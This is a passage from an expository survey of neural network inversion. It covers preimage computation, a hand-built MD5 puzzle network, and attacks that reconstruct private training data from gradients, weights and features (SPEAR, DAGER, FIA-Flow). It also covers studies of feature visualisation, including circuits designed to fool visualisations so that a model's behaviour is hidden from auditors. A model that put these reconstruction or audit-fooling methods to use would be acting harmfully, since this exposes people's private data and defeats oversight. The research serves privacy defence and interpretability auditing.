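| Aircraft | PREMAP, inner | 15 | 10.8 | 0.91 |

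The exact parking preimages have only 13 pieces on average, out of about a million activation patterns for two layers of ten neurons. Most of the 53 minutes probably went on patterns that turned out to be impossible. INVPROP was faster than PREMAP and gave a tighter outer region on this task. Zhang and colleagues adapted INVPROP to produce an inner region too, by using it to bound the inputs that violate each condition and keeping the inputs outside those bounds. INVPROP's running time grows roughly with the square of the number of layers if it refines the bounds in every layer, whereas the time PREMAP takes to use the output constraints grows in proportion to depth.

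PREMAP also handled networks too large for the exact method. For a controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, it took almost ten minutes and 677 pieces to cover 75% of the preimage from inside, within a limited range of inputs. For MNIST, Zhang and colleagues used a network with six layers of 100 neurons. They started from one image, allowed every pixel to change by a small amount, and asked which of the resulting images kept the right label, rather than looking for every image the network would label as, say, a "3". For changes of up to 0.06, two pieces covered the whole region in about three seconds. At 0.09, covering 75% took 563 pieces and six minutes.

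These regions are tiny compared with the space of all images, even though raising the limit from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies their volume by (7/6)^784, or about 10^52. When the pixels in a 3 × 3 patch at the centre of the image could take any value, the method covered everything in under three seconds. With a 4 × 4 patch, it covered only 43% after more than eight minutes. Provable bounds can therefore describe an image classifier's behaviour near a chosen image, but so far not the full set of images in a class.

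*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024) shows that listing every region in which a network satisfies a safety condition is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic problem like 3-SAT. Its method, ε-ProVe, instead finds most of the safe area using statistical estimates of the network's output range, so its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

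### Jane Street's puzzle network

The hardness proofs rely on networks designed to encode a difficult problem. Jane Street, a trading firm, published such a network as a puzzle, with all its weights. It returns 0 for almost every text input, and solvers had to work out what it was for.

Accounts of the puzzle's release date differ. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network*, a solver's write-up dated 2 May 2026, gives February 2026. Jane Street writes that it was thinking about a puzzle "early last year" and published it "last February", but also mentions a second puzzle that was already out, so February 2025 is also possible.

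Jane Street describes how a university student named Alex solved it. He noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, a sign that somebody had built the network by hand. Its last two layers compare 16 computed bytes (whole numbers from 0 to 255) with 16 fixed targets. For a byte v and its target t, they compute

ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1)

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v equals t and 0 otherwise. The network adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it returns 1 only if every byte matches. According to the write-up of May 2026, all other inputs give −15, while Jane Street says they give 0. A final ReLU would explain the difference, since it turns negative numbers into 0. Without one, only inputs with no matching bytes would give −15, and an input with three matching bytes would give −12.

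Gradient ascent has no gradient to follow for a byte unless the byte is already next to its target. When v is more than 1 above its target, the slopes of the three terms are 1, −2 and 1, which add up to zero. When v is more than 1 below, all three slopes are zero. A final ReLU would remove most of the gradient that remains near the target.

Exact inversion of these two layers, by contrast, is trivial, because the targets can be read off the biases. The difficulty lies in the other 2,719 of the network's 2,721 linear layers, which compute the 16 bytes from up to 55 characters of text. Alex first turned the whole network into an integer linear program, with an extra variable for each ReLU to record whether it was active. The solver ran without finishing, so he simplified the network:

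1. He merged neurons that merely copied a value from the layer before. In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the neurons did nothing else.
2. Where all of a neuron's incoming weights were positive, its ReLU never had a negative number to remove, so he passed the neuron's inputs directly to the next layer.
3. He merged neurons that had exactly the same inputs.

These and similar steps reduced the program from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish. Alex then worked out, layer by layer, the largest value each neuron could reach, and found that many could only be 0 or 1. This let him switch to a SAT solver, a program for logic problems, with a true-or-false variable for each value each neuron could take. After a day, the SAT solver had reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000, but it got no further.

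Alex then asked what kind of function someone would choose to make the puzzle interesting, and suspected a hash function. Such a function turns a text of any length into a short string of bytes, and is designed to be easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The layer widths supported this idea, since they followed a 48-layer pattern that repeated 32 times. He ran some texts through the network, compared the 16 bytes before the final test with the results of common hash functions, and found that they matched MD5.

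The network's result differed from MD5 for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex spent two days matching neurons to the variables of the MD5 algorithm and traced the fault to the first seven layers, which stored the length of long texts incorrectly. He hoped that the fault would make the hash reversible, but it did not. Jane Street told him that the fault was unintentional.

With all of a network's weights, a solver can compute the output for any input, so exact inversion is a well-defined problem. But if the weights implement MD5, inverting the network is at least as hard as inverting MD5. A method that could quickly invert every ReLU network would therefore also break hash functions like MD5. Simplifying one such network removed redundant copying but left the hash calculation.

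The solution is probably not unique either, although the May 2026 write-up describes it as the only input that passes. There are about 10^61 texts of 31 printable characters, but only about 3 × 10^38 possible MD5 hashes. If MD5 spreads the texts evenly, more than 10^22 of them share the target hash, and the network would accept them all.

Alex found the intended answer by searching a much smaller set. Hints in the puzzle suggested two lower-case English words separated by a space. He had already tried all 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words without success, but a longer list contained the answer. The write-up gives it as "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Without the assumption about English words, trying texts at random would take about 3 × 10^38 attempts on average.

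## Recovering actual private data from gradients, weights and intermediate features (2017–2026)

Maximising a class score usually finds at best a typical member of the class, because the search isn't aimed at any particular photograph. It can still find a training example if one lies at a peak of the score. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues tested this in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), using a classifier trained on 20 points around a circle, with labels alternating between two classes. Searching for the highest and lowest outputs recovered 7 of the 20 points. On networks trained on small photographs or handwritten digits, the same search gave only noisy or blurry pictures typical of a class.

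To identify an individual example, an attacker needs richer information that depends on that example. The gradient computed from a photograph during training has one number per weight, often millions in all. The final weights also depend on the training examples, and a photograph can produce thousands of activations in a middle layer.

Researchers have called many such attacks "data reconstruction", but Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that the term had no rigorous definition. This paper is different from the survey of explanation attacks with the same abbreviated title. The attacks differed in whether the attacker saw one fixed model or compared a model before and after an update, whether the attacker had the weights or could only query the model, and how closely the attacker's own data resembled the private data.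 Wen and colleagues propose defining an attack by the information the attacker has and the data the attacker wants to reconstruct. They also want evaluations to measure how closely a reconstruction matches a particular example and what share of the dataset the attack recovers.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker wants to reconstruct |
|---|---|
| the gradient from one training step | the examples used in that step |
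| the final weights | examples from anywhere in the training set |
| the activations of a middle layer | the input just processed, which may never have been a training example |

### Dividing one gradient by another

Federated learning lets several organisations, such as hospitals, train a model together without pooling their records. A server sends out the current model, each participant computes a gradient on its own data, and the server combines the gradients to update the model. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz described information leaks from this kind of training in 2017. The attacks below assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the rules but tries to reconstruct the participants' data from the gradients it receives.

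In the simplest case, a participant uses a single example x, and the network's first layer computes z = W·x + b. Let δ_i be the derivative of the training loss with respect to z_i, the value of neuron i before its activation function. Since z_i = Σ_j W_ij·x_j + b_i, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i · x_j
∂L/∂b_i = δ_i

Dividing the first line by the second gives x_j, so dividing a row of the weight gradient by the matching entry of the bias gradient gives the whole input. The server needs only one neuron with a nonzero δ_i, and can do this without the label or any information about what the data look like.

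Suppose the input is (0.8, 0.3) and the first neuron's bias gradient is δ = 0.5. Its row of the weight gradient is (0.4, 0.15), and dividing that row by 0.5 recovers the input. If a second neuron has δ = −2, its row is (−1.6, −0.6), and dividing by −2 gives the same result.

Now suppose the participant averages the gradients of two examples, (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.9).

| Neuron | δ for each example | Average weight gradient | Average bias gradient | Result of the division |
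|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | (0.35, 0.75) | 1 | (0.35, 0.75) |
| 2 | −2 and 1 | (−0.7, 0.15) | −0.5 | (1.4, −0.3) |
| 3 | 0 and 3 | (0.3, 1.35) | 1.5 | (0.2, 0.9) |

Neuron 1 returns a mixture of a quarter of the first example and three quarters of the second. Neuron 2 returns twice the first example minus the second, which isn't a valid pair of pixel values. Neuron 3 returns the second example exactly, because its ReLU was inactive for the first. Neurons active for just one example are rare in larger batches. If each neuron is active for a random half of the examples, about 1 in 52,000 is active for exactly one example in a batch of 20.

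### Matching gradients by search

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced a more general attack in 2019, in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The attacker makes up an input x′, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts x′ until this matches the gradient g that the participant sent:

minimise over x′: distance(∇L(x′), g) + λR(x′)

For a batch, x′ stands for several inputs. The formula is the same as for other searches in this field, except that the quantity to match is a gradient with respect to the weights. The method applies to many kinds of network, but the search may stop before the gradients match. Geiping and colleagues developed a version for images in 2020.

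*SPEAR* (2024) tested that version on ImageNet photographs and reported a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 19.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 10% of the brightness range. The researchers gave the attack the correct labels and an image prior, and it took 18 minutes per batch.

### SPEAR: solving for a whole batch of images

SPEAR is also the name of the paper's own attack, which recovers whole batches exactly without labels or an image prior. It applies to fully connected layers with ReLU. For a batch of b examples, the weight gradient is

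G = D·Xᵀ

where each column of X is an example, and the matching column of D holds its δ values for all the neurons. G therefore has rank at most b, far below its size if the batch is small. A singular value decomposition splits it into L·R, with b columns in L and b rows in R. Under mild conditions there is exactly one b × b matrix Q for which

D = L·Q and Xᵀ = Q⁻¹·R

The attacker now has to find only Q. For 20 colour photographs of 720 × 720 pixels, this reduces the number of unknowns from about 31 million to 400.

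The zeros that ReLU puts into D make it possible to find Q. In a newly initialised network, about half the entries of D are zero, because a neuron's δ is zero for every example that leaves it inactive. If b − 1 neurons are all inactive for the same example, they usually supply just enough equations to determine that example's column of Q, up to its scale. The attacker does not know which neurons these are, and proceeds by trial:

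1. Pick b − 1 neurons at random and find a vector q that gives zero when multiplied by their rows of L.
2. Compute L·q for all the neurons. If the guess was right, this is a column of D, up to scale, and about half its entries are zero. A wrong guess mixes several columns and leaves few zeros, so the attacker discards it.
3. Repeat until there are enough candidates, then choose b of them that best agree with the ReLU pattern of the reconstructed inputs.
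4. Use the bias gradient to set the scales, and compute the inputs.

The attacker can then run the reconstructed inputs through the network and check that they produce the right gradient, but there is no comparable check for a face reconstructed from a class score.

For a batch of b images, the chance that a random choice of neurons works is roughly b in 2^(b−1). That is about 1 in 26,000 for 20 images, and each extra image nearly halves it. On a network of six layers with 200 neurons each, SPEAR recovered 99% of batches of 20 images exactly, apart from numerical errors, in under three minutes per batch. This held for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including 720 × 720 pixel photographs. At 24 images, the success rate fell to 63% because more batches exceeded the experiment's limit of 2 billion trials. With 2,000 neurons per layer, SPEAR recovered every batch.

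Search and exact inversion can also be combined. The approximate images from Geiping and colleagues' attack indicate which neurons were probably inactive for each example, which helps SPEAR choose its neurons. In a preliminary test, the combination exactly recovered all ten batches of 50 images and six of ten batches of 100, though the batches of 100 came from a network with 2,000 neurons per layer. On batches of 50, search alone reached a PSNR of 26.5, while the combination reached 124.5.

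For convolutional networks, SPEAR recovers only the inputs to a later, fully connected layer, and a separate feature inversion is then needed to approximate the photograph. Participants can protect themselves by adding noise to their gradients, which makes the model somewhat less accurate, or by using secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of many participants' gradients.

### DAGER: checking words against a gradient

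An attacker has an advantage with text, because each token (a word or part of a word) comes from a known list. A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. An attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the text, then multiplies these vectors by weight matrices. *DAGER* (2024) uses the gradient of one of these matrices. Every column of this gradient is a combination of the embeddings in the batch, by the same formula as for SPEAR but with the factors in the other order.

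If the batch contains fewer tokens than an embedding has dimensions, these columns normally span a subspace that contains the embedding of every token in the batch and almost never that of any other token. With three-dimensional embeddings, for example, two tokens span a plane, and a third token's embedding is very unlikely to lie exactly in that plane. But three tokens normally span the whole space, so every token in the vocabulary would pass the test.

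DAGER runs this test for every token at every position. In one GPT-2 batch of 32 texts with 391 tokens, it reduced the possible first tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. A second test, which uses the gradient of the next attention layer, left exactly the 32 correct first tokens. DAGER then extends each text one token at a time and applies the second test to each extension. This works for GPT-2 and LLaMa-2 because the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. In BERT, each vector depends on the whole text, so DAGER has to test whole sentences, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

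The table gives ROUGE-1, the percentage overlap in single words between the recovered and original texts, for batches of film reviews. LAMP is an earlier attack that searches for text whose gradient matches the observed one.

| Attack and model | 1 text | 8 texts | 32 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP, GPT-2 | 31.4 | 6.8 | – | – | – |
| DAGER, GPT-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
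| DAGER, LLaMa-2 7B | – | – | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |
| DAGER, BERT | 100.0 | 37.1 | – | – | – |

More text can be recovered from LLaMa-2 than from GPT-2 because its embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, compared with GPT-2's 768. Recovery declines sharply for GPT-2 because the test becomes ineffective once the number of tokens approaches the number of dimensions. Length alone does not prevent recovery, as DAGER perfectly recovered the one tested batch that consisted of a single legal text cut to 512 tokens.

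### Solving for training images from the final weights

Haim and colleagues recovered training images from a trained network's weights alone, without the separate gradients computed during training. They used a mathematical result about the weights that training ends up with. The result applies to ReLU networks that are "homogeneous", meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive number α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. Fully connected and convolutional networks have this property if only the first layer has biases and no connections skip layers.

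Suppose such a network f has weights θ and separates two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Once it classifies every training example correctly, training with the usual logistic loss keeps increasing the weights. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved that, for infinitely small training steps, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i·f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example

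This is called a maximum-margin problem, because it is equivalent to keeping the weights at a fixed length and making the smallest value of y_i·f(x_i) as large as possible. At a stationary point, the weights satisfy

θ = Σ_i λ_i · y_i · ∇_θ f(x_i; θ)

with every λ_i at least zero. The multiplier λ_i can be positive only for examples on the margin, where y_i·f(x_i) is exactly 1, so the attack cannot recover the others.

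The attacker knows θ and can compute the gradient for any input, but doesn't know the training examples or their multipliers. Haim and colleagues start with twice as many random images as there are training examples, assign each of the two labels to half of them, and minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. They add penalties for negative multipliers and for pixel values outside the valid range. An attacker who doesn't know the size of the training set needs only an upper limit on it.

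Their main networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. One learned to separate animals from vehicles using 500 CIFAR-10 images and classified 77.6% of new images correctly. Another learned to separate odd from even digits using 500 MNIST images and classified 88.0% correctly. The attack recovered slightly noisy but very similar versions of dozens of training images. It also recovered all 20 of the points around a circle.

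The researchers ran the search 100 times with different settings, which gave about 100,000 candidate images for each network, and picked the best ones by comparing them with the real training set, which an attacker would not have. Training also followed the theory closely, with a million passes through the data and very small starting weights in the first layer. The experiment shows that the weights contain recognisable training images, but not that an attacker could tell them apart from the failed candidates.

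### More classes, weight decay and larger models

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the attack to classifiers with more than two classes. They counted a reconstruction as good if its structural similarity to a training image was above 0.4, where 1 means identical. They recovered 101 of 500 CIFAR-10 images from a ten-class network and 40 of 500 from a two-class one, and attribute the difference to the ten-class network having more training examples on the margin. The ten-class network classified only 32% of new images correctly. The scoring averaged the candidates closest to each training image, so it required access to the training images.

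They found a simpler route to the same kind of equation through weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. If training minimises

Σ_i loss(f(x_i), y_i) + (μ/2)·‖θ‖²

then at the minimum the derivative with respect to θ is zero, and so

θ = −(1/μ) · Σ_i loss′_i · ∇_θ f(x_i; θ)

where loss′_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. This holds for many loss functions, including those for predicting a number. It also does not depend on slow convergence to a maximum margin, which helps explain why weight decay made the attack work on networks with ordinary starting weights and on a small convolutional network. The largest test used 5,000 training images and 10,000 neurons per hidden layer, and recovered some images at lower quality.

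Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, attacked classifiers trained on embeddings from large image models such as CLIP. They reconstructed the embeddings instead of the pixels, so the method can handle models for high-resolution photographs. They also grouped similar candidates to find good reconstructions without seeing the training set, which removes one of the main objections to the earlier experiments.

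*ImpMIA* (2025) notes that the attack reconstructs data only from training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly from simple fully connected networks. *ImpMIA* uses the equation for the easier task of deciding which examples from a given pool were in the training set. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports better reconstructions from wider networks in a test with 100 training examples.

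### Many training sets can satisfy the same equation

The animals-and-vehicles network has about 4.1 million weights, and its 500 training images contain about 1.5 million pixel values. Haim and colleagues suggested that having more equations than unknowns might explain their success, but acknowledged that nothing guaranteed a unique solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) that the solution is often far from unique.

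A linear classifier f(x) = w·x shows why. Its gradient with respect to w is x, so the equation becomes w = Σ λ_i·y_i·x_i. Suppose the training set contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled 1. The shortest w that gives each point an output of at least 1 is (1, 1), with both multipliers equal to 1. A training set with the single point (0.5, 0.5) and a multiplier of 2 leads to the same w. The pair (3, −2) and (−2, 3) also leads to it, as does the pair (101, −100) and (−100, 101), again with multipliers of 1. All these points lie on the margin, so knowing the margin does not help an attacker choose between them.

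In a ReLU network, the gradient with respect to the weights is an affine function of the input as long as the same neurons stay active. One can therefore merge two examples with the same label and the same active neurons into a weighted average, or split one example into two on opposite sides of it, without changing the right-hand side of the equation. Counting equations is misleading because many of them are redundant.

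Refael and colleagues also proved that, for two-layer networks, the alternative training sets can be arbitrarily far from the real one if the real examples leave some direction of the input space unused. In MNIST images, for instance, pixels near the edges are almost always black. If a pixel is zero in every training image, the attacker can split an image into two copies, one with a positive value at that pixel and one with a negative value. But an attacker who knows that pixel values cannot be negative can rule out this pair, so the theorem applies to attackers who lack such basic knowledge about images.

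In one experiment, Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 points at distance 1 from the origin, in 784 dimensions, and started the attack from random points at various distances. Every run fitted the equation about equally well, but the reconstructions were worse the further the starting distance was from 1. In another experiment, they added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR images before training. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 they failed entirely. Many reconstructions looked like averages of several images, as expected from merging.

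They suggest keeping such a shift secret as a defence, but acknowledge that an attacker may be able to infer it from the model. They also argue that longer training can make a network safer, because examples can be split further apart when the network fits the equation more closely. Haim and colleagues had found that longer training improved their reconstructions. The two claims are compatible because the theorem is about how far away other solutions can be, while Haim and colleagues tested which solution a search finds when it starts in roughly the right range.

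The ambiguity also depends on ReLU. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) proves that the equations can determine the training examples exactly for sufficiently wide two-layer networks whose activation functions are polynomials of degree three or higher. The gradient of such a network is nonlinear in the input, so the gradient at the average of two examples generally no longer equals the average of their gradients. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (October 2026) points out that the equations also depend on the training algorithm, and examines whether choosing a different one could reduce the leak.

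### Features sent from a device to a server

Some phones and cameras run only the first layers of a network on a photograph and send the resulting activations to a server, which computes the rest. This reduces local computation, and the photograph stays on the device. However, anyone who obtains the activations can attack the user's privacy by using feature inversion to try to reconstruct the photograph.

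Ren, He and colleagues, in *What Your Features Reveal*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR conference, introduced an attack of this kind called FIA-Flow. The attacker does not need the network's weights, only a small number of images together with the activations they produce. The attack relies on a ready-made image autoencoder, which compresses pictures into codes and turns codes back into pictures:

1. One trained network converts the stolen activations into an approximate code z_s.
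2. A second predicts the correction v that would move z_s to the photograph's true code.
3. The autoencoder's decoder turns z_s + v into an image.

The correction takes a single step, whereas many diffusion methods need dozens. The supplement to *What Your Features Reveal* justifies the single step with a theorem that the error in the final code equals the error in the predicted correction. That equality follows directly from the definition, so whether one step is enough still depends on how accurately the second network predicts the correction.

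Ren and colleagues report more faithful reconstructions than earlier attacks on several networks, including ResNet and the object detector YOLO11. As in FeatInv, some of the detail may come from the decoder instead of the activations. To test for leakage, they have a vision-language model describe the original and the reconstruction, then judge whether the descriptions agree about the scene and its objects. In one example, sponsors' logos on people's shirts appear in only one description, yet the model judged the images consistent. A positive result therefore means that the attacker learned roughly what the photograph showed, which may be harmful enough, but it doesn't establish that the attack recovered identifying details.

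A second score measures how similar the two descriptions are. For a painting of a sailing ship, four attacks scored between 0.900 and 0.917, but the model accepted only two of the reconstructions.

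## Whether feature visualisations explain a unit (2020–2026)

A feature visualisation has no original to compare it with, but if it shows what a unit detects, someone who has studied it should be able to tell which new photographs will activate that unit. From 2020, a group of researchers based mainly in Tübingen tested whether people could do this, using visualisations made with the widely adopted method of Olah and colleagues.

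### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, studied channels from many layers of GoogLeNet. In the main version of their task, participants saw nine images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly, either all synthetic or all photographs. They then saw two new photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low one, and had to pick the high one, which guessing would get right half the time.

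| Reference images | First experiment (10 people) | Second experiment (23 people) | Second experiment, one reference image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | close to 50% | – | – |
| synthetic | 82% | 72% | 64% |
| photographs | 92% | 91% | 73% |

Synthetic images clearly contain some information about the unit, but photographs were more helpful in every comparison. In the first experiment, participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and more confidently with photographs. Participants who knew the technique, or at least this kind of network, did no better than those who did not. Borowski and colleagues also compared random channels with ones that Olah and colleagues had chosen as easy to interpret. Accuracy was slightly higher for the chosen channels, but the difference was not statistically significant.

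Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task, since the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. This is a good reply if the aim is prediction, but participants can predict correctly without knowing what the unit detects. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and the photographs that activate it most show lawn mowers on grass. A participant who thinks it detects mowers will still usually pick the right photograph. Advocates of synthetic images claim that these images separate the cause of an activation from the things that usually accompany it, but the task doesn't measure whether they do.

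### Covering part of a picture

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test whether feature visualisations help people predict how changing an image affects a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered in a single colour. They placed the square to keep the activation as high as possible in one copy and as low as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a unit detects dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

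Fifty crowd workers completed the task in each of five conditions. They were right 60% of the time without reference images and about 67% of the time with nine synthetic images. Accuracy was practically the same with nine photographs, with a mixture of the two, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The differences among these four conditions were well within the margins of error (3 to 5 percentage points).

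Two of the researchers who had designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so lack of effort does not explain the low scores. The researchers also tried simple rules that ignore the unit. Choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63%, and so did choosing the copy whose covered patch had contained less variation. Reference images of any kind therefore added only about 4 points to the score one can get by assuming that units respond to conspicuous things.

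The task has limits. The square covers about a sixth of a 224 × 224 image, so it may hide much more than the relevant feature, or only part of it. Accuracy varied greatly between units: participants did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, and worse than chance on another. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. A difficult task makes it harder for one kind of reference image to outperform another, so the study could have missed a small advantage for synthetic images. But it found no sign of the large advantage one would expect if synthetic images isolated the causes of a unit's activation and photographs did not.

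### Newer and larger networks

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and newer networks might have clearer units. A larger network, for example, can use separate units for features that a smaller one has to combine in one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the task of choosing between two photographs. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million.

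With photographs as reference images, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every network the researchers tried them on. The researchers did not try them on the vision transformers because they knew of no well-justified way to make visualisations for those models.

Synthetic images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50. This suggests that adversarial patterns are one reason visualisations are hard to read. Photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images even for the resistant network.

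With synthetic images, accuracy tended to be lower for networks that classified photographs better. This trend is hard to interpret because the visualisation method was developed mainly on GoogLeNet. The study automatically adjusted the method's two most important settings for each network, but not the rest of it. The score of 80% is also too favourable, because the test photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. Accuracy was much lower for photographs with less extreme activations.

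*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026) examined features found by sparse autoencoders instead of individual units. Its 377 participants had to predict where in a new image a feature would be active, or describe what the feature represents. The study compared two vision transformers trained on labelled images with four general-purpose "foundation models", such as CLIP and DINOv3. Features of the foundation models were consistently harder to interpret than those of the labelled-data models of the same size. Interpretability was also unrelated to performance on any benchmark the study examined. Like the earlier study, it found that a more capable network does not automatically have clearer features, even though sparse autoencoders are designed to extract clear ones.

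### A circuit that changes the visualisation

The networks in these experiments were not designed to mislead anyone. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first released in 2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether someone could design a network that did. They call a visualisation method unreliable if two units can have the same visualisation but behave differently on the data that matter.

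Suppose a network has a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. The aim is to build a unit A that behaves like F on photographs but has the visualisation of D. This takes a third component, E, which classifies the network's input and returns 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from a visualisation search. The units are then wired together as

A = ReLU(D − k·E) + ReLU(F + k·E − k)

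where k is a constant at least as large as any value that D or F takes. On a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is ReLU(D − k) = 0 and the second is F. On a synthetic image, E is 0, so the first term is D and the second is ReLU(F − k) = 0. With k = 100, D = 5 and F = 8, for instance, A is 8 if the image is a photograph and 5 if it is synthetic. During a search, the gradient passes only through D, so the search ends with a picture of a doughnut.

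The circuit depends on E, which has to distinguish photographs from images produced during a visualisation search. This is easy because a search starts from random noise and ends at a synthetic image without passing through anything like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network for this task on about 1.3 million photographs and 472,500 images from various stages of visualisation searches. It classified 99.49% of test images correctly.

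They then added the circuit to every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer, so that each class had the visualisation of a different class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. When they replaced D with a filter whose weights were a picture, such as the *Mona Lisa*, the search reproduced that picture. A visualisation from this circuit can look entirely convincing, whereas people could see that something was wrong with the fooling images of 2014.

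A second method needs no classifier. It adds a term to an existing unit y:

y_new = y + ReLU(v − c)

Here v is the response of a new filter and c is a threshold that natural images never reach, so the added term is always zero for them. The new filter contains a share of the original one, so a search that raises y also raises v. Because visualisations activate units much more strongly than photographs do, v eventually passes c and begins to determine the picture. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to give all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical visualisations without any change in the network's accuracy.

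A company might use such methods to hide part of a model's behaviour from a regulator, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that outside auditors should not rely on feature visualisation. In their scenario, the company can change the model in any way but cannot control the visualisation method, its settings or its random starting point. They accept that a specific trick is easy to detect once it is known, but expect new tricks to follow. An auditor with the weights could also look for an unexplained classifier. Units that never activate on natural images are weaker evidence of tampering, because ordinary training also produces them.

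Checking visualisations against photographs would expose the feather unit, since the photographs that activate it most would show feathers. But this check can fail, because someone can also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most, as Nanfack and colleagues showed in 2024 and Geirhos and colleagues note.

### Visualisations inside an ordinary network

The fooling circuit works by sending photographs and synthetic images along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues asked whether something similar happens in unmanipulated networks. They argue that if a visualisation of the class "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as a cat photograph across the layers.

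They chose ten ImageNet classes and made ten visualisations for each class's unit in GoogLeNet's last layer. Then they compared pairs of images by the rank correlation between their activations in each layer, which measures how closely the layer's values keep the same order, from low to high, across the two images. They scaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes.

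In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored about 0, meaning that a cat visualisation was no more similar to cat photographs than a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one visualisation method, one network and the units of its last layer. The comparison also depends on position, because it uses a value for every channel at every position (802,816 values in the largest layer). A visualisation with cat ears scattered across it could therefore score low even if it activated the right channels. Some difference is also to be expected, since a synthetic image is supposed to leave out things that merely accompany cats. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to explain away, though,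 because Olah and colleagues had described some of these layers as detecting parts of objects.

### What the extremes say about the rest

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about what a user could learn from a perfect visualisation. They assume the search returns the inputs that give the unit its highest and lowest values, along with those values. The user then predicts the unit's value at every other input using any rule, including a person's judgement.

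Without any visualisation, one can always guess that a unit's response is halfway between its minimum and maximum, and the error is then at most half the unit's range. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller worst-case error for most of the classes of function studied. For any unit, the class contains another function with the same extremes on which the rule's error is at least half the range.

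Two linear units show why. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let

f = 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2
g = 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2

Both units have their minimum, 0, at (0, 0) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. At (1, 0), however, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. Any prediction based only on the visualisations would be the same for both units, so it would be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. Nor can a reader tell from the visualisations whether a unit's value at (1, 0) is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

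| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user predict its value, exactly or approximately? | Can the user tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no |
| it belongs to a neural network, trained or not | no | no |
| it is piecewise affine, like a ReLU network | no | no |
| it never decreases when an input increases | no | no |
| it is convex | no | no |
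| it changes no faster than a known rate | no | only if the rate is low |
| it is affine, with several inputs | no | no |
| it is affine, with one input | yes | yes |
| it is constant | yes | yes |

"No" in the table means that there is no guarantee, though a particular rule may still work well on a particular unit. Participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, so visualisations can help. Geirhos and colleagues explain that the way people read the images may happen to suit the units of real networks. That way of reading would then fail on other functions with the same extremes, and a user cannot know in advance which kind of unit they are looking at.

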